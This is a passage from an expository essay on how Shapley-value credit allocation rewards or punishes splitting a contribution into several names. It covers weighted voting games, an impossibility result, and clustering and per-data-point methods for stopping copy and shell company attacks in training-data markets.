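The random order of entry explains the difference between Alice and the sole applicant. When the names are copies of each other, only the first to enter adds anything, so extra copies make their owner arrive earlier on average. When the names are parts that are useless separately, they add nothing until the last one enters, so extra parts make their owner arrive later. Alice wants to arrive late because her money is useful only after Bob's has arrived. A sole applicant also wants to arrive after the employer, but copies make the applicant more likely to arrive first.

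Newton is in the opposite position. Each project in the table is worth 100, and he adds that value only if he arrives before Leibniz. He would gain by publishing calculus under two names, and lose by splitting it into two halves that are each useless alone.

| | Player who needs a partner | Player with a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| One name | 50 | 50 |
| Two copies | 33.33 | 66.67 |
| Two indispensable parts | 66.67 | 33.33 |

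Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) proved part of this pattern in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*. They showed that in any submodular game, meaning one with diminishing returns, a player never lowers its total Shapley value by entering a second copy of itself. In their example, a player adds 3 on its own, 2 on average when it joins one other player, and 1 when it joins both others. Under one name, these amounts have equal weight, so the player gets 2. Under two names, the weights become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the player's total rises to 2.33.

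Many splits fall between these extremes because the parts can each achieve something separately but overlap. The effect of splitting then depends on how other players change the interaction between the parts, which is what two names achieve together minus what each would achieve without the other. With just one other player, this interaction can be calculated first with that player absent, and then with that player present, counting only what the names add to what the player achieves alone. Subtracting the first figure from the second and dividing by six gives the increase in the total share from splitting.

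If the project is again worth 100, the figure for Alice's two donations is 0 without Bob and 100 with him, because with Bob the donations achieve 100 together and nothing separately. She therefore gains 16.67. For a sole applicant who uses two names, the figure is 0 without the employer and −100 with the employer, because each name alone adds 100 and the two together also add 100. The applicant therefore loses 16.67.

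In *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*, Segal (2003) derived a condition of this kind for the reverse question of when two players gain by merging.

It corrects a statement by Sempere, who proposes that a group that merges into a single agent should get the sum of its members' values. He calls this the irrelevance of cabals and says the Shapley value violates it by giving the merged agent less, so agents have a reason to split as much as possible. That is true of the puppy rescuers, but two applicants who merge raise their combined share from 33.33 to 50. Seven who merge raise theirs from 12.5 to 50, much as workers gain by forming a union. But if only two of the seven merge, their combined share falls from 3.57 to 2.38.

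### Splitting votes

Political scientists know the same problem as the "paradox of size". In a weighted voting game, each player has a number of votes, and a coalition succeeds if its votes reach a quota. A party that splits in two before an election may gain or lose power even if the two new parties together have the same number of votes.

Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014), in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, give an example with three players who have two votes each. By symmetry, each has a Shapley value of 1/3 of the total. If one of them splits into two players with one vote each, the result depends on the quota:

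- With a quota of 6, everyone is indispensable and the splitter's total rises to 1/2.
- With a quota of 5, it falls to 1/6.
- With a quota of 4, it stays at 1/3.

They prove that with n players, splitting into two names can multiply a player's share by at most 2n/(n + 1), always less than 2. At worst it leaves the player with 2/(n + 1) of the original share, so with many players the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain. Using more names can increase the loss. If two players have five votes each and the quota is 6, a player who splits into two names cuts their share from 1/2 to 1/3, and one who splits into five single votes cuts it to 1/6.

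Finding out whether a profitable split exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. This gives little protection in practice. Aziz and colleagues tried every way of dividing one player's votes in two in random games with 5 to 24 players, and found a profitable split in over 95.5% of the games. Most splits were harmful, though, so a player who split at random would usually end up worse off.

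### An impossibility theorem

Burnat and Davidson prove that no payment rule can give every name its Shapley value and also guarantee that nobody gains by splitting. The proof uses only Alice's tactic. If A and B are both indispensable to a project worth 1, the rule must pay each 1/2. If A enters as two indispensable names, the rule must pay each of the three names 1/3, so A gets 2/3 instead of 1/2.

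The theorem is narrower than it sounds. Its first requirement fixes the payments, so the theorem shows only that the Shapley value rewards some splits. But the proof works for any efficient and symmetric rule, because those two conditions force equal shares when everyone is indispensable. Equal division and the nucleolus therefore also reward some splits.

Counterfactual value is more vulnerable to Alice's tactic. The project fails if any account withdraws, so each of her two accounts has a counterfactual value of 15, and her total doubles from 15 to 30. Adding a second name lowers the total when either name would be enough. A sole applicant has a counterfactual value of 100 under one name but 0 under two, because the employer could lose either name and still have the other.

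Sempere suggests that the Banzhaf index avoids the problem when a group can only succeed or fail. The index averages a player's marginal contributions over all coalitions, weighted equally, while the Shapley value averages them over all orders of entry. The two give players different proportions, although Sempere describes the index as the Shapley value with a different normalising constant. An employer with two applicants gets four times as much as each applicant under the Shapley value and three times as much under the Banzhaf index.

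The unscaled Banzhaf value removes the gain from a second name. Han and colleagues prove that entering two copies leaves a player's total unchanged, and Burnat and Davidson find the same for Alice's kind of split. In a two-person project that needs both people, A gets 1/2 under one name or two, and 3/8 under three. But these values don't add up to what the group achieved. When A uses two names, each of the three names gets 1/4, so a quarter of the value goes to nobody. Scaling the payments up to distribute all of it gives each name 1/3 again, so A gains from splitting.

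### Grouping similar contributions

Burnat and Davidson instead propose a way to look behind the names in markets for training data, where a seller can open several accounts, upload the same examples to each, or make slightly altered copies.

Their method links any two examples that are similar enough and puts all examples connected by a chain of links into one cluster. It then removes the duplicates within each cluster, calculates Shapley values with the clusters as the players, and divides each cluster's value among the accounts that contributed to it. A seller gains nothing from tricks that leave the clusters and their deduplicated contents unchanged, provided that the false accounts together get the same share as one honest account would.

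To test the method, they simulated a market in which eight sellers each had 60 examples for training a simple classifier. One seller tried various attacks. The table shows that seller's payment after each attack divided by its payment for honest behaviour, averaged over 50 runs. A ratio of 1 means the attack didn't change the payment.

| Attack | Shapley value of each account | Clusters of similar examples | Clusters based on true ownership |
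|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies across several accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Near copies across several accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Data divided among three accounts, no copies | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |

Clustering turned a 74% gain from copying into a small loss. It had no effect on the third attack, in which the seller divided the data between accounts without copying any of it, because the examples in different accounts were not similar enough to reveal their common owner. To detect this kind of split, a market would need evidence about the accounts, such as identity checks, licences or patterns of behaviour.

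With a looser threshold for "similar" data, the gain from dividing the data rose from 1.60 to 1.84, because the method started to merge the data of unrelated sellers. It divided each cluster's value equally among the accounts in it, so a seller with several accounts in a mixed cluster took several shares. Dividing the value according to the number of distinct examples each account contributed reduced this problem in the simulations, but it requires a fixed rule for who owns an example that several accounts have uploaded.

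The right threshold also depends on the kind of data. For near copies of news articles, a similarity threshold of 0.90 or lower eliminated the gain, while at 0.95 or higher the attacker still got 1.78 times the honest payment. For photographs, thresholds of 0.90 and above worked, although the attack had raised the payment by only 7% in the first place.

Similarity can't establish ownership even when the threshold is right. Newton and Leibniz would look like one seller with two accounts. Clustering groups their work, values it at 100 and gives them 50 each, which is the correct Shapley value. But if Newton opens a second account and the method divides the cluster equally, he gets 66.67, the same as he would without clustering.

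### Shell companies

Data valuations often treat each company's whole dataset as one player. A company can then split its data among subsidiaries and claim a share for each. This attack defeats clustering. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) call it a shell company attack and set out to stop it in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*.

They prove that the attacker gains on average if a model's expected performance follows a learning curve that flattens quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose any one data point is worth 8, any two are worth 12 and all three are worth 14. Company A owns two points and company B owns one. If each company enters as one player, A gets 9 and B gets 5. If A registers each of its points under a separate subsidiary, there are three interchangeable players who get 4.67 each, so A's total rises to 9.33.

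Lee and colleagues propose calculating the Shapley value of every data point and paying each company the sum for the points it owns. A then gets 9.33 whether it registers as one company or two. Lee and colleagues prove that this is the only rule that meets group versions of Shapley's conditions and ensures that a group's value never depends on how others divide themselves up. The rule removes the reward for splitting by paying every company as though all of them had already split into single data points. B therefore gets 4.67 even if A honestly registers as one company.

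They tested the rule on copyright payments, using an image generator they had trained further on 30 logo images from each of four brands. When they divided Google's and Sprite's images into two groups each, the older method gave both brands larger royalties, while the new rule's payments stayed stable. For pictures generated from the prompt "A logo by Vodafone", the older method even gave Google and Sprite more than Vodafone.

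The same idea would stop Alice, because if every dollar is a player, her 1,000 dollars and Bob's 1,000 get half the credit each, however many accounts they come from. It works less well if Alice gives money and Bob gives time, because someone has to decide how many dollars count as one hour. Changing that number changes the shares, so each would have a reason to argue for smaller units of their own contribution.

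Paying for each data point also makes copying easier, since a company no longer needs a second account. If two companies own the same record, worth 100, each gets 50. If one of them uploads it three times and extra copies add nothing, there are four interchangeable points, each worth 25, so that company gets 75. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that stopping both copiers and shell companies, for every measure of a model's performance, is still an open problem. Burnat and Davidson suggest combining the two methods by clustering the copies, then adding up the values of each owner's clusters, but this requires a way to split the value of a cluster with more than one owner.

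Companies can also gain by corrupting their data during the valuation. Zheng and colleagues proposed Truth-Shapley, which removes this incentive by treating each company as a single player, but that gives companies a reason to set up subsidiaries. Adding up the values of separate data points removes the reason to set up subsidiaries but rewards corrupting data again. To use Truth-Shapley safely, a market's operator therefore has to know which accounts belong to the same company.
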